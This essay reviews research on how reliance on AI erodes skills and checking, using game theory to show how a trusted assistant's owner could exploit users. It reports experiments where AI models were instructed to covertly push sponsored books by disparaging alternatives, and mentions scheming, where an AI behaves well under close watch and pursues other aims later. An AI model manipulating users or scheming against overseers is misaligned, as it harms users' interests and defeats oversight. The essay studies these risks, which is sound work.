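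Another explanation, from Pedersen and colleagues, is that the effect is real but fades once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors were still using it on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. In that case, the Polish doctors may have lost alertness rather than skill, or lost a little skill that they quickly rebuilt through practice. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, over a period in which the less experienced would have improved anyway, and three did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, though there too it is difficult to separate AI's effect from the passage of time.

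*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI and doctors' diagnoses and treats the Polish result as an early signal that does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. The Polish researchers agree that their work raises a hypothesis but does not settle it. Settling it would require a trial that randomly assigns individual doctors, not just particular days, to work with or without AI for several months, and then tests all the doctors without AI.

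### People who learn with AI help

Experiments of that kind exist for learners, though they last minutes or hours instead of months. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether software developers learn less about a new tool when an AI helps them use it. Both were researchers at Anthropic, which had no obvious commercial reason to want the answer they got. According to Anthropic, they recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who used the programming language Python every week but did not know Trio, a library of ready-made code for handling several tasks at once. All the engineers built two features with Trio and then took a quiz. Half had an AI assistant, and the other half had only documentation and web search, according to The Decoder.

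The engineers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, according to Engineer's Codex, and they did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the ability to find faults in code, a skill programmers need to check an AI's work. Because the engineers were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, the difference is good evidence that AI help caused people to learn less in that session, though the size of the effect is uncertain with a sample of 52.

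The engineers' scores seem to have depended heavily on how they used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked questions may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 1,222 participants in all. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could use a chatbot that had been given the answers. The experimenters then removed the chatbot without warning and set everyone three more problems. The chatbot group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

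Part of this gap came from a flaw the researchers pointed out. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants who worked alone but kept weak participants who copied the chatbot's answers. In a second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant, while the gap in skipped problems shrank to 10% against 7% and was not statistically significant.

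Participants who said they had mostly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Differences between the people who chose each approach may account for some of this gap. People who had the chatbot but never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who had no chatbot. Neither group got any AI help, so AI can't explain the difference between them. People who decline help are probably better at fractions or more determined.

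The randomised comparison is sounder, but it doesn't show that AI damaged an ability people already had. The participants without a chatbot had just done 11 similar problems alone, with the correct answer shown after each mistake. Most of those with a chatbot had skipped that exercise. The six-point gap may therefore come from missed practice, which is the first step in Bainbridge's argument. Irritation at losing the chatbot may also explain some of the gap, since nobody's pay depended on correct answers.

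Two other studies fit this pattern but do not prove cause. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available, then without it again. They asked for help more often when they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and compared their records on an open practice site, where nobody enforces a ban on AI, with their entry into supervised contests that prohibit it. Yao starts from the premise that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work even if one used AI to learn and the other to avoid practising. If so, neither an employer nor the programmer can tell from finished work whether the skill is still there.

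The evidence is therefore strongest that AI can stop people acquiring a skill while they use it to do the exercise for them. It is much less certain whether AI removes skills people already have, or whether either effect happens on a large scale over years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to find out. Controlled experiments can test what people can do unaided, but only in small groups. AI companies have usage records for vast numbers of people, but can't tell from them what those people could do without the AI.

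### Does overseeing an agent make a person worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own while a person approves or corrects them. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". A reviewer needs expertise, critical judgement and a clear picture of what the agent is doing, and they argue that long use of agents weakens all three.

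The paper states a position and reports no experiment. Some of the research it cites is closely related to the claim. Experienced developers who oversaw coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Developers also described feeling distant from code they were supposed to review. Other evidence is less closely related. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI, which is weak evidence about whether they would overlook a dangerous command. Liu and colleagues list that study among those with small samples.

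Much of this evidence can't distinguish reviewers who have become less able from those who are tired, hurried or bored. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already handled 50 requests stopped a dangerous command less often than those at the start, but they presumably still knew what a dangerous command looks like. To show that oversight makes reviewers less able, researchers would have to test how well rested reviewers find faults, have some of them oversee agents for months while others do the task themselves, and then test both groups again.

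Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train AI systems partly on signs of human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that produce confident, simplified plans, which make careful review harder still. The loop is plausible and does not require anyone to intend it, but Mitchell and colleagues do not claim to have observed it.

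They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They say a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, often faster than she can follow. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses. This is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but not evidence that it will fail. Their evidence that people are already struggling is largely self-reported.

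### Calculators, autopilots and washing machines

People have always given up skills to tools, mostly without regret. Most people today can't do long division quickly or find their way by the stars, and they seem no worse off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make this case about the Polish study in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, doctors practise that part less and put their effort into something else, such as examining hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the use of calculators and autopilot.

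Reallocation can be worthwhile, and a fall in unaided performance doesn't by itself show harm if doctors will nearly always have the tool. The Polish researchers did not measure whether the doctors had become better at anything else, so the letter's explanation is as untested as the one it challenges. The letter also treats reallocation as safe only where hospitals preserve the abilities people need when the machine is absent, faulty or misleading. Autopilot is a doubtful example of harmless replacement because, as Budzyń and colleagues point out in their reply, heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying.

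*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* gives another reason to question the comparison between AI and earlier tools. People who make it have usually assumed that a new tool, however disruptive, leaves the way people learn skills intact. A clerk who got a calculator stopped adding columns by hand but still had to learn what the figures meant. An AI that can do both the beginner's exercises and the expert's work may interrupt that learning.

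A calculator also differs from the shopper's assistant because anyone can check it against another calculator in seconds, and its manufacturer gains nothing from a wrong sum. The shopper can't check a recommendation so quickly, and the assistant's owner earns a commission when it is skewed. So the long history of harmless deskilling is reassuring about tools whose makers want them to be right, but much less so about tools whose owners can profit from errors that users no longer have the skill to recognise.

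### An accounting firm and the cost of leaving

Losing a skill also makes a machine harder to give up. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software for fixed-asset accounting, which is recording a company's buildings and equipment and writing down their value over time. When the firm gave up the software, the accountants found they no longer understood the work well enough to do it comfortably themselves.

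The researchers explain this as a set of feedback loops. As the staff came to rely on the software, they grew complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge, and checked its results less closely. Their skills weakened, which gave them more reason to rely on the software. The firm as a whole also grew complacent, and neither workers nor managers noticed the loss of skill while the software was running. The accountants remained answerable for the results.

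The study covers only one firm, and the researchers reconstructed events afterwards, with no tests of what the accountants could do before the software arrived. The loops they describe are a reasonable interpretation, not a measured effect. They also did not find that the software's supplier was cheating anyone. The case is most useful for what it suggests about the difficulty of leaving. The firm found out how much it depended on the software only when it stopped using it, so any earlier estimate of that difficulty would have been too low.

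A supplier can profit from that cost. Suppose a firm pays $20,000 a year for its accounting software and a rival offers an equally good product at the same price. To switch, the firm would have to spend $30,000 on transferring records, retraining staff and correcting mistakes. Over three years, its current supplier could charge almost $10,000 a year extra and staying would still be cheaper than switching. If the staff have also forgotten how to do the work, and the firm must pay experts another $30,000 to set up and check the new system, the supplier could charge almost $20,000 a year extra. Instead of raising its price, it could, for example, sell the firm's data or let the service deteriorate.

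Not every supplier will do this. Some worry about their reputation, and many need to attract new customers who can still choose. Companies that expect to profit from captive customers later may also compete for them with low initial prices, which give customers some of that profit in advance. This may be why the shopper's assistant was free. But customers can bargain for such discounts only if they foresee how dependent they will become, and the accounting firm did not.

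People can also lose their exit through other people's decisions. A benefits office might introduce an online system, stop accepting paper forms and retrain the clerks who processed them. An applicant who could fill in the paper form perfectly would then depend on the online system. If it treated her badly, she could complain, but the office couldn't easily offer her the old route, because the forms and the people who understood them would be gone. Often this happens without anyone planning it, because each person who moves to the new system makes the old one more expensive to run for those who remain, just as the review site closed after enough readers had stopped visiting.

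An employee who is supposed to supervise a machine can be stuck in much the same way. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that to intervene, a person must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it. An organisation that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so creates an illusion of human control. A clerk may see that the system has rejected a valid claim but have no way to override it. A customer's power usually comes from being able to leave, because a supplier has less reason to listen to a complaint when it knows the customer will stay.

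### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from customers to whole societies. Companies and governments serve people partly because laws and elections oblige them to, and partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can strike, stop buying or refuse to cooperate, and that possibility gives their wishes weight even when nobody acts on it.

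The paper argues that AI could gradually remove this leverage. A company that replaces workers with AI has less to fear from a strike. A state that draws its revenue from automated industry and runs its offices with AI depends less on its citizens' work and consent. Each replacement may be sensible, and those who hold back may lose out to competitors. The effects could also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence the laws that protect workers. All this could happen without any AI rebelling, and people might understand it quite well but have little left to bargain with.

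This argument about the future is theoretical, and there are serious objections to it. People would still own property and have votes, and institutions often serve people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and the people who run pension systems expect to grow old themselves, so the example doesn't show how institutions would treat people if they needed almost nobody. Another objection is that people would have AI too, and could use it to watch their governments, compare suppliers and organise. That would help as long as their AI systems acted in their interests and were about as capable as those of the institutions they faced.

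The strongest objection comes from history. Machines took over most farm work in rich countries, and the people who left the land did not become powerless. Many of their descendants gained higher wages, the vote and public pensions. But factories, offices and armies still needed them in large numbers, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a technology that could do both the old jobs and the new ones. If some important work still requires people, they will keep some of the leverage that farm workers' descendants had, and the argument will be much weaker.

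## When it pays not to check, and how an exploiter can use that

People who rely on a machine check it less, and they find checking harder as their skills fade, but checking less can still be reasonable. A shopper gains little from an assistant if she still researches every purchase as thoroughly as before. Checking a recommendation is worthwhile only if the chance that it is skewed, multiplied by what she would lose if it were, outweighs the time and effort of finding out.

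Suppose the assistant skews one recommendation in 50, each skewed recommendation costs her $10, and a check takes a few minutes that she values at $1. If she never checks, she loses an average of 20 cents per purchase, which is less than the $1 cost of checking. Checking would pay only if the assistant skewed more than one recommendation in ten, or if each skewed one cost her more than $50.

If a million customers each make ten purchases and all reason this way, they lose $2 million in total, though none of them has made a mistake. Checking all ten million purchases would cost them more, at $10 million. Checking would save them money only if a few checks could protect everyone, which is the argument for leaving it to auditors or regulators.

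Dependence makes checking more expensive because people lose skills and alternatives, so a sensible person will let more exploitation pass. Once the shopper has forgotten which features matter and the review site has closed, a check might cost her $5, and the assistant could skew almost half its recommendations before checking became worthwhile.

To use the rule, she also has to know how often the assistant skews its recommendations, and experience is a poor guide to rare events. If one in 50 is skewed and she checks her first 20 purchases, she has a 67% chance of finding nothing wrong. People draw conclusions from such runs of luck even when their lives are at stake. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes a 2015 near miss involving railway workers near Doncaster. They had walked back along the track once that day without having the trains stopped,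 so they assumed they could safely do it again after lunch.

### How much checking is enough

By this rule, the shopper is right never to check, even though she misses every skewed recommendation. Her case supports Moray and Inagaki's objection that misses prove nothing without a standard for how often to look. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they added that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". An assistant that hides the prices of rival products makes checking harder, and a customer who then stops checking is responding sensibly to the design.

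Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they calculated how people in a flight simulation should divide their attention when one of several tasks is automated, then compared the result with data from earlier experiments. People whose automation had constant, high reliability divided their attention less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, though growing complacency should have had the opposite effect.

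In their model, the best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. This conflicts with the simple rule that a more reliable machine needs fewer checks. The best pattern depends on the penalties the modeller assigns to checking and to missing something, so it can show that some behaviour is wrongly called "complacent", but not how often people should check in general.

### When the other side responds

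The assistant's owner chooses how likely a recommendation is to be skewed, and may choose differently if customers stop checking, so the chance is not fixed, as we have assumed so far. Tsebelis (2014), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, first printed in 1989, used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent as if he were the weather. Someone without an umbrella can decide whether to go out by estimating the probability of rain, but a driver deciding whether to speed has to consider that the police are also deciding whether to patrol.

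Game theorists study such cases with the inspection game. In the version below, a check costs the customer $1 and always saves her from the $10 loss. The owner gains $10 if the customer accepts a skewed recommendation and loses $40 in refunds and lost business if she catches it.

| | Owner ranks honestly | Owner skews the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Customer −$1, owner $0 | Customer −$1, owner −$40 |
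| Customer does not check | Customer $0, owner $0 | Customer −$10, owner +$10 |

If the customer never checked, the owner would always skew the ranking, and she would then want to check. If she always checked, the owner would stay honest, and she would be wasting her dollar. So in the only equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, both act unpredictably.

The owner has to skew recommendations at a rate that makes checking and not checking equally good for the customer. If he skews a share *x* of them, not checking costs her an average of $10 × *x*, while checking costs $1. The two are equal when *x* is 10%. In general, the exploitation rate equals the cost of checking divided by the loss from a skewed recommendation.

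Her checking rate likewise has to leave the owner with no reason to prefer skewing or honesty. If she checks a share *y* of the time, skewing earns him an average of $10 × (1 − *y*) − $40 × *y*, while honesty earns him nothing. The two are equal when *y* is 20%. The checking rate therefore equals the exploiter's gain divided by the gain plus the penalty.

Each side's behaviour thus depends on the other side's costs. If the cost of checking falls to 50 cents, the owner has to cut the exploitation rate to 5%, because at any higher rate the customer would always check. If the penalty rises from $40 to $90, the customer checks only 10% of the time instead of 20%, and the exploitation rate stays at 10%. The higher penalty would deter the owner if the customer kept checking as often as before, but she has less need to check, and checking less cancels the extra deterrence.

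The game also shows that the opening example, with one skewed recommendation in 50 and no checking, would be unlikely to last. An owner who noticed that nobody was checking could skew five times as many, or 10%, before customers had a reason to start. At that rate, customers would lose an average of $1 per purchase, the same as the cost of checking each one. A patient owner might do better still by keeping the rate just below 10%, so that customers never had a reason to check, but he would have to resist taking more in the meantime.

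Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, noted that many field studies had not found less crime where punishments were higher, and that the inspection game could explain this. But Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, argued from laboratory evidence that punishment does deter, because people think only a few steps ahead. A potential offender may react to the bigger fine without working out that inspectors will check less because of it. Also, someone who is indifferent between checking and not checking has no reason of her own to check exactly 20% of the time.

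The result also fails if the checker keeps to a fixed rate. If an auditor always checks 15% of recommendations, each skewed recommendation earns the owner an average of $2.50 when the penalty is $40, but loses him an average of $5 when the penalty is $90. A penalty is therefore more useful when someone has promised to keep checking than when each customer decides for herself whether to check.

Cheaper checking may have drawbacks that the game leaves out. Huang (2007), in *To Trust or to Monitor*, studied employers who can either monitor their workers or rely on their trustworthiness, which workers develop only if it benefits them. When monitoring becomes cheaper, workers become less trustworthy, and the total cost of keeping them honest may rise. Something similar could happen if a company's engineers came to see honest rankings as the auditor's job. But that is a reason to keep checking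 once it has begun, and it doesn't help a customer who can't afford to check at all.

### Stopping because everything looked fine

The shopper checked during her first month and stopped because she found nothing wrong. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) analysed an inspector who does the same in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*. In their model, conditions switch at random between a risky state, in which opportunities to cheat arise, and a safe state, in which there are none. The inspector cannot see which state she is in. Catching a cheat proves that conditions are risky, and the longer she inspects without catching anyone, the safer they seem. If she stops inspecting, she learns nothing more, even though conditions may change.

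They compared several ways of deciding when to inspect. An inspector who ignores her records and goes by the long-run average risk does as well over time as one who studies them but inspects only when the immediate danger justifies it. Studying the records doesn't help the second inspector because she stops inspecting as soon as conditions seem safe, and so doesn't notice when they get worse. An inspector who also values what she might learn does better. She inspects less often when the risk seems low, but doesn't stop.

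The inspector's wish to learn also deters cheats. They know she will check more often than the immediate danger warrants, so they cheat less than they would if she considered only that danger. But this advantage disappears if they can see her records, because they can then work out how worried she is and adjust.

The owner of a shopping assistant may be in that position. The owner can see which recommendations the customer accepts without comment and, if the assistant also runs her web browser, when she last visited another shop. The model does not fit this case exactly, because it assumes many potential cheats who each act rarely and ignore any effect on later inspections. The owner deals with the same customer for years and so has reason to consider what she will do next.

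### Earning trust in order to exploit it

An owner who thinks ahead can behave well until customers stop checking. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models this as a game in which two players choose, over many rounds, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*, which is larger than *c*. Two cooperators each gain *b* − *c*, and two defectors gain nothing. If only one defects, the defector gains *b* and the cooperator loses *c*. A shopping assistant, for example, could cooperate by recommending what the customer asked for, or defect by pushing her towards something more expensive. The customer cooperates by continuing to use it.

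The trusting player in their model starts by checking every round and copying what her partner did in the previous one, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. Once her partner has cooperated for a set number of rounds, she cooperates automatically and checks only with probability *p* in each round. If a check reveals a defection, she returns to tit-for-tat for good. The exploiter cooperates until she trusts him and then defects every time.

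Suppose the benefit is 4, the cost is 1, the relationship lasts 50 rounds and trust takes three rounds to form. Honest and exploitative partners do equally well in the first three rounds, so only the other 47 matter. A partner who keeps cooperating earns 3 in each of those 47 rounds, or 141 in total.

An exploiter earns 4 a round until she catches him, and nothing afterwards. He always collects in the first of the 47 rounds. He collects in the next one only if she did not check, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, in the one after that with a probability of (1 − *p*)², and so on. Adding these up gives his expected earnings:

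4 × (1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁷) ÷ *p*

If she checks 10% of the time, he earns about 40, because she catches him after about ten rounds on average. If she checks 1% of the time, the exploitation lasts about 38 rounds on average and he earns about 151, which is more than he would have earned honestly. He earns the same from exploiting her as from acting honestly when she checks about 1.3% of the time.

This threshold is so low that a customer who checked at that rate would probably not check even once in the 47 rounds, yet the small risk of losing her would cancel the exploiter's advantage. On these assumptions, people can check very rarely and still be safe, as long as they never stop checking altogether.

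The threshold rises to about 3.4% if the benefit is 2, the value Han and colleagues normally use, because cheating is more profitable relative to honesty. It rises to about 3.7% if the benefit stays at 4 but the relationship lasts only 20 rounds, because an exploiter has less future business to lose. It falls to about 0.7% if the exploiter doesn't know when the relationship will end and each round has a 2% chance of being the last, even though the average length is still 50 rounds.

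### When trust succeeds

To find out which strategies would last, Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tended to copy whoever was earning more. Besides the trusting player and the exploiter, the strategies were tit-for-tat, which checks every round, and two that never check, one that always cooperates and one that always defects.

Trusting players were the most common when a check cost up to about 0.3, in a game where cooperating cost 1. Tit-for-tat also did well when checks were free, but it declined quickly as the cost rose. When checking costs were high, most players always defected, but there was still more cooperation than in simulations without the trust-based strategies.

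The size of the stakes mattered most in short relationships. Over 20 rounds, trust did best at medium stakes. When the stakes were very low, checking took too much effort for what cooperation could bring. When they were a thousand times the normal level, exploiters took over, because there were too few rounds for cooperation to make up for one betrayal. In longer relationships, trusting players remained the most common even at high stakes. A customer who has used an assistant happily for years would therefore be wise to check again before letting it choose her mortgage, especially if she expects to stop using it soon.

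Success also depended on how often trusting players checked, and an intermediate rate worked best. Players who checked constantly lost too much of their payoff to checking, while those who hardly ever checked were exploited for longer. When checking reduced payoffs only slightly and trusting players still rarely did it, their presence lowered cooperation in the whole population, because exploiters could survive by taking advantage of them.

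*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, extends the model to other games and to players who sometimes defect by accident. Constant checking can then do harm, because one slip between two tit-for-tat players can set off a long run of retaliation, whereas a trusting player often overlooks it. In the original game, trust increased cooperation most when players made errors in about 2% or 3% of their moves. But reducing the checking rate from 25% to 4% lowered cooperation in that game, and raised it only in games where partners had less to gain by cheating. Whether a customer should check a machine less often therefore depends on whose interests it serves as well as how reliable it is.

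Perret and colleagues suggest that the exploiter's strategy also describes scheming, in which an AI system behaves well while its developers watch it closely and pursues other aims once they relax. They have not fitted the model to any AI system. They cite an experiment in which people who had to pay to see their partner's past actions looked less often, and less in later rounds, much as the trusting player does.

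People also sometimes behave like the exploiter. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* describes experiments in which participants decided whether to trust partners who knew in advance when they would be monitored. The partners complied when they expected monitoring and took advantage otherwise. The participants did not anticipate this, and treated good behaviour under monitoring as a sign of good character. If customers make the same mistake, an assistant that performs well during a free trial will earn more trust than it deserves.

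### How an exploiter can escape the checks

The figures above assume that a check always reveals the truth. If the customer recognises only one in ten of the skewed recommendations she checks, checking 10% of the time deters an exploiter no better than perfect checks 1% of the time, and he earns about 151 instead of 40. So a customer who has lost the skill to judge washing machines may check quite often and still have little protection. If the owner has hidden the skew so well that no comparison would reveal it, extra checks are useless.

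The exploiter in the model also defects in every round once he has gained her trust. Cheating less often would not help him much if discovery still ended the relationship. If she checked 10% of the time and her checks always caught cheating, an owner who cheated in one round in 50 on average would earn about 136, less than the 141 from honesty. He would seldom be caught, but he would gain little from cheating so rarely.

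The owner has a better chance of profiting if he takes less each time, because a small overcharge is harder to recognise. Suppose he takes an extra 0.5 per round instead of 1, and the customer notices in only one check out of 20. If she checks 10% of the time, he earns about 147, which is more than he would earn honestly. She may also excuse a small discrepancy as an error, in which case her tolerance of honest mistakes would protect him too.

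Even if she catches him, he faces the penalty in the model only if she stops cooperating. If she has nowhere else to go, the owner might apologise, rank honestly from then on and keep earning 3 a round. With perfect checks 10% of the time, he would then make about 151 by exploiting her first, again more than by being honest throughout. Dependence therefore weakens the deterrent by making exploitation harder for the customer to discover and to punish.

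Customers could make up for much of this by warning one another, which the model does not include. If 100 people each check 1% of the time and share what they find, there is a 63% chance in any round that at least one of them is checking. Checking rates too low to protect a single customer could therefore be enough to protect the group. But customers benefit from warnings even if they never check, so each may leave the checking to others. Warnings can also be false. Perret and colleagues point out that reviews take time to verify and that language models make convincing fakes easier to produce. Sharing also helps less when an assistant gives every customer a different ranking, because a customer who finds that hers is honest learns little about anyone else's.

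## Exploitation that people do not see

An exploiter can escape notice by counting on his victim not to look for evidence she could find, or by keeping the evidence out of everything she can see. If the shopper's assistant recommends an overpriced washing machine, she could find out by opening another shop's website. But if a shop charges her more than her neighbour for the same machine, her screen shows only her own price. Vigilance would protect her from the assistant's recommendation, but she would discover the shop's price difference only if she and her neighbour compared screens.

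The difference matters because dependence makes people look less, which harms them only if looking would have revealed the exploitation. Researchers have studied what people notice when someone else pays for the advice they get, when companies set each person's prices or pay individually, and when an app or chatbot pushes them towards a bad choice.

### Advice that someone has paid for

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built a shopping assistant much like the one in the washing-machine example. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software picked a fifth of the books at random and treated them as sponsored.

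One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and fetched five books at a time. For one of these groups, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For the other three, it had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of those three groups got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. For another, the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

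| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1 point (could be chance) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5 points |
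| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so listing sponsored books first had little effect. Instructing the AI models to persuade people had a large effect, and the results did not differ significantly between the five models.

The models wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and almost always used superlatives for it. They also attached warnings to the other books or made them sound dull. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model had talked down the alternatives. That doesn't prove that talking them down caused the choice, since the models chose their tactics as each conversation went along. The models rarely lied, so checking their factual claims would have revealed little of the bias, which was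 mostly in how enthusiastically they described each book.

After the task, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books it favoured. A participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had perceived no bias, so the average score is lower than the share of people who noticed something. When the chatbot was told to persuade but not told to hide it, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. This suggests that other participants could have spotted the bias if they had looked for it, although those who noticed may simply have had the clumsiest chatbots.

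When the persuasion was hidden, only 14.6% of people reported bias, but the chatbot's effect above the 20% expected by chance fell by about half. An owner who wants to stay hidden therefore has to give up some of the sales.

The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with labels, a difference that could be due to chance. With groups of about 400, the true reduction could also be around 12 points or zero, so the result does not show that labels are useless. The comparison is also imperfect because Salvi and colleagues ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, with different participants.

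People who could read the word "Sponsored" next to a book averaged only 35.1% on detection. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants registered the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments. Alternatively, people who had been told openly about the promotion may have answered "no" to the question because they didn't regard it as bias. In that case, the score understates how many of them knew about the promotion.

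None of these readers depended on the chatbot, since they typically spent about 11 minutes on the whole experiment and had no habit of trusting this assistant. People can evidently miss steering without being dependent. The experiment does not show whether months of use would make them less alert or more suspicious. Participants were also told not to look the books up online, which ruled out a check that a careful shopper would normally make.

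### Whether the readers lost anything

Salvi and colleagues assigned sponsorship at random, so sponsored books were on average no worse than the others the chatbot found. A reader whom the chatbot persuaded to choose one may have enjoyed it as much as the book she would have chosen herself.

To see how much people valued the books they had chosen, Salvi and colleagues offered everyone $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then told participants about the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let them decide again. In the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, a drop of roughly one in seven, so most of those who had kept the book still chose it over the money.

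Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion created real conviction, but the test is crude. The books cost $7.40 on average, and well over half of participants preferred a dollar, so for most people we know only that they valued their book at less than $1. If the chatbot had moved someone from a book she valued at 80 cents to one she valued at 30 cents, she would have taken the dollar either way. The chatbot had also partly shaped her opinion of the book. The decision she made after learning the truth is better evidence, but she had still not read the book, or a fair description of the ones she had passed over.

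The clearest losers were the unsponsored books' authors and publishers. About 78% of people chose an unsponsored book from the search page, but only 39% did so after talking to the persuasive chatbot. The chatbot often warned people against these books for no good reason.

In a real shop, sponsorship would not be random. The manufacturers willing to pay most for a recommendation are likely to be those that earn most from each sale, sometimes because their prices are high. Customers steered towards their products would then tend to lose money, as the shopper loses $40 on her washing machine. Advertisers might also match products to people's tastes, which would make the persuasion more effective and the purchases less disappointing. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect people's choices without their noticing, but the argument that this leaves them worse off depends on how sponsors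 behave outside the laboratory.

### A one-sided question

An assistant can also steer a customer by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives the example of two pairs of headphones with equally good batteries. Pair B is much more comfortable, while pair A is much better on a third feature, such as sound quality. An assistant trying to sell pair B asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The customer truthfully says comfort, and the assistant recommends pair B.

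That is good advice for a customer who cares most about comfort. A customer who cares most about sound, and only slightly more about comfort than about batteries, would give the same answer and get the same recommendation, but she would be better off with pair A. The two conversations would be identical, so nobody reading them could tell which customer got the wrong headphones.

In Li's test, an AI model asked simulated customers one question each, and a separate program with no information about sponsorship chose the product. Across 40 cases, the program chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% of the time after deliberately one-sided ones. The one-sided questions left the simulated customer worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. An AI judge examined 20 conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the customer's answer, including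 in five conversations where the customer did clearly worse than she could have.

Li's test had no human participants, and every case had the same simple structure. Telling the model that the platform would benefit from one product, without telling it to omit anything, changed no choices. The test therefore shows what is possible but not what shopping assistants do.

An outside auditor who reads the questions can see that they left something out, as the AI judge did when Li separately asked it about omissions, but only the customer knows whether she cares about sound. But to object, she has to remember that headphones differ in sound quality and that nobody asked her about it. The shopper who no longer remembers which features matter in a washing machine would probably answer the question and accept the recommendation.

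### Prices that only one person sees

In July 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered eight companies to explain the pricing tools and services they sell to other businesses. FTC staff (2025) described what they found in documents from six of the companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Together, the six had at least 250 clients, including grocery chains, clothing shops and online casinos.

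Some tools set prices for a whole group of shops. Others collect information about one person, such as where she is, what she has bought, how far she scrolls down a page and what she leaves in her basket. A shop can use this to decide which price, discount or product to show her. In one of the FTC's examples, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on her first page of results. If she also chooses fast delivery for infant formula, the shop may infer that she is in a hurry and will not haggle over the price. Several of the companies said their tools increased clients' revenue by 2% to 5%, and several claimed that profit margins rose by 1% to 4%.

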